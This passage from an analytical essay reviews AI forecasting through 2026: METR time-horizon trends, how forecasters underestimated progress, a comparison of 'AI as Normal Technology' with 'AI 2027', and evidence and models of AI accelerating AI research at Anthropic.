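| 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 89 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for that update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The trend since 2023 was therefore about right, although the comparison is loose because METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In January 2026, though, forecasters could not tell from the data which of the three trends to extend.

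In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in March she raised her guess to over 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The horizon was about 40 hours in November, so her first forecast was too low and her second looks too high.

The data are also least reliable for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Fitting a curve that levels off would not help, because METR sees no sign of a slowdown from which to estimate the ceiling. S-curves fitted to early sales have the same problem.

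Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not be equally hard at every task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the recent acceleration more pronounced, because the horizon took 713 days to grow from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60, mostly through the easier range, and then more than quintupled in 273 days in the harder one.

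Other measures have sped up too. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index, and found that the best score began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies started training models to reason at length. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted different curves to four measures and checked each curve against data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A forecast that extended the older trend in early 2024 would therefore have been too low. DeLong made the opposite error in 2002 when he extended the productivity boom.

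### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked how well forecasters had done since early 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), the public, AI experts, the heads of AI companies, and Todd himself. Many of the forecasts came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he had joined in August 2025.

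| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
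| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. His own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were badly wrong, although he had expected more progress than most people. Only the company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. He thinks someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

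The Forecasting Research Institute had found a similar pattern in a tournament it ran in 2022. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters also gave AI a 7% to 20% chance of scoring as high as it did on each of three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while experts gave it 21% to 44%.

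FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, shows how much a simple baseline could have helped. The best models solved under 2% of the problems when the set came out in November 2024 and about 25% in August 2025. The table extends those two scores along a straight line and along an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%.

| | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 37% | 58% |
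| S-curve | 60% | 95% |
| Outcome | 40% | 94% |

The straight line was more accurate at first and the S-curve was more accurate later, so neither was clearly more reliable. But both were well above Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026, a score that AI passed within months. Todd says he erred by taking a midpoint between the long-run trend and the faster one since 2024, and by thinking in percentage points, when going from 2% to 4% on such a test takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

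Progress was even faster on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OpenAI's agents also solved the Navier–Stokes problem that September, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had expected a bigger gap between exam problems and new discoveries, and had given AI a 7% chance of solving one of the most famous open problems by the end of 2027.

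Revenue forecasts were also too low, but by a smaller margin. The superforecasters' $90 billion would have been a reasonable forecast for mid-2026. Todd's forecast may prove too high, since he expected leading AI companies to earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. Revenue partly measures adoption, because it depends on what customers will pay for, and even $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's output.

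Todd's list overstates how consistently forecasters underestimated AI. In another survey, respondents expected AI to score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best score was 81%. The misses in the table also share a cause, the fast progress since early 2025, so they amount to a few independent results at most, as do Kahn and Wiener's successes in computing. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

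### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

Two publications from April 2025 have come to represent the two ways of forecasting AI. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. The scenario *AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development.

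| | AI as Normal Technology | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Methods may improve quickly, but test scores overstate how useful AI is | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence, within 2027 |
| Adoption | Decades, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous | First inside AI companies, with some jobs lost elsewhere by late 2026 |
| Effects | Gradual, as firms and laws adapt | Vast by 2030, with human extinction in one of two endings |

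Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their argument about adoption on Paul David's account of electric motors. They add that AI often has to learn from real use, and that safety limits how fast it can do so, as it did with driverless cars. Their claims about capability are harder to score because most have no date. One such undated claim is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and other political events.

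*AI 2027* makes many predictions with specific dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, raised this to 75% in July. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, far more than the $38 billion that the scenario gave the largest AI company.

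At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from its publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the final acceleration would start around the end of 2027. That is about a year later than the scenario forecast, but much earlier than the dates most experts were giving in 2025. It is too early to check the most important forecasts, which are about automated research and superintelligence.

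The economic record so far gives little reason to prefer either view. Daily use of AI at work is still uncommon and total employment has barely changed, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the AI 2027 scenario also describes a mostly ordinary economy in 2026. High test scores don't favor either view. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with three of the people who wrote the scenario that AI would probably soon master most existing tests and might still fail at everyday tasks. They also agreed that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology, so they disagree mainly about whether and when such AI will exist.

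Kokotajlo and his co-authors have changed their forecast dates repeatedly. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved it to mid-2028, mainly because of METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. By August they trusted that measure less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what task length would amount to an automated coder, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Their November forecast, which followed a METR report on Anthropic, is much more dramatic.

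### AI that helps to improve AI

The best argument against comparing AI with electricity is that AI now does part of the research that improves AI, whereas better motors did little to help engineers design the next motor. If better AI makes the next improvement come sooner, progress could speed up in a way that a forecaster would not expect from studying factories in the 1920s.

There is now some direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing used to train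 models) did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the remaining evidence concerns models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

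Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two units out of three, the total must reach six and algorithms must contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before.

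Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing matter equally,

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

so if the computing stays the same, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But people judge this poorly. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved enormously since then, though people's ability to judge their own speed may not have.

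The same model also supports the reply that computing still determines the pace of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments. In his version of the model, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing 0.45, so making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take 5.3 times as much labour with the same computing, or 2.5 times as much of both. If the company increases both, AI's contribution to labour explains only 55% of the speed-up in this example, and Tadepalli puts its share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%. This doesn't contradict METR on training compute, because computing for experiments is a separate input. But Anthropic could have to keep buying more chips to sustain the acceleration.

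In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than five times the usual estimate for GPT-4 in 2023. A forecast of capabilities based only on the size of training runs would therefore have been far too low. AI researchers can also help find better algorithms, which strengthens the case for a feedback loop. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

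Computer chips are a closer precedent for AI than electric motors, because engineers have used computers to design the next generation of chips for decades. Yet for most of that time, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and the pace did not increase. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A technology can therefore help improve itself for a long time without its progress accelerating, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. However, people using chip-design software still had to come up with the ideas themselves, and it is uncertain how much of that work AI can take over.

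AI is still noticeably weaker on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a normal part of its own research, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Companies can train models intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but it is much harder to check whether a research direction is good. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

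Results from real work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own research and 41 times what Google found. With a gap that large, "a week of work" poorly describes what AI can do in an office or a laboratory. The gap matters less for the growth rate unless it keeps widening, which Naam says it does.

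Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the feedback loop is now strong enough to justify a return to their original dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's report that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

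They reached these dates in several ways. Extending self-reported speed-ups gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. Either the model was badly wrong about how AI speeds up research, and its new date deserves little trust, or METR's estimate is too high. If the total acceleration were the lower figure of 1.4, AI's part would be only about 1.3.

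A second METR study in late 2027 could test the feedback loop. If AI gave research a one-time boost, Anthropic should make about as much progress between October 2026 and October 2027 as it would have made in two years at the old rate. If the boost is compounding, Anthropic should make clearly more than that, even if its supply of chips grows no faster than before.
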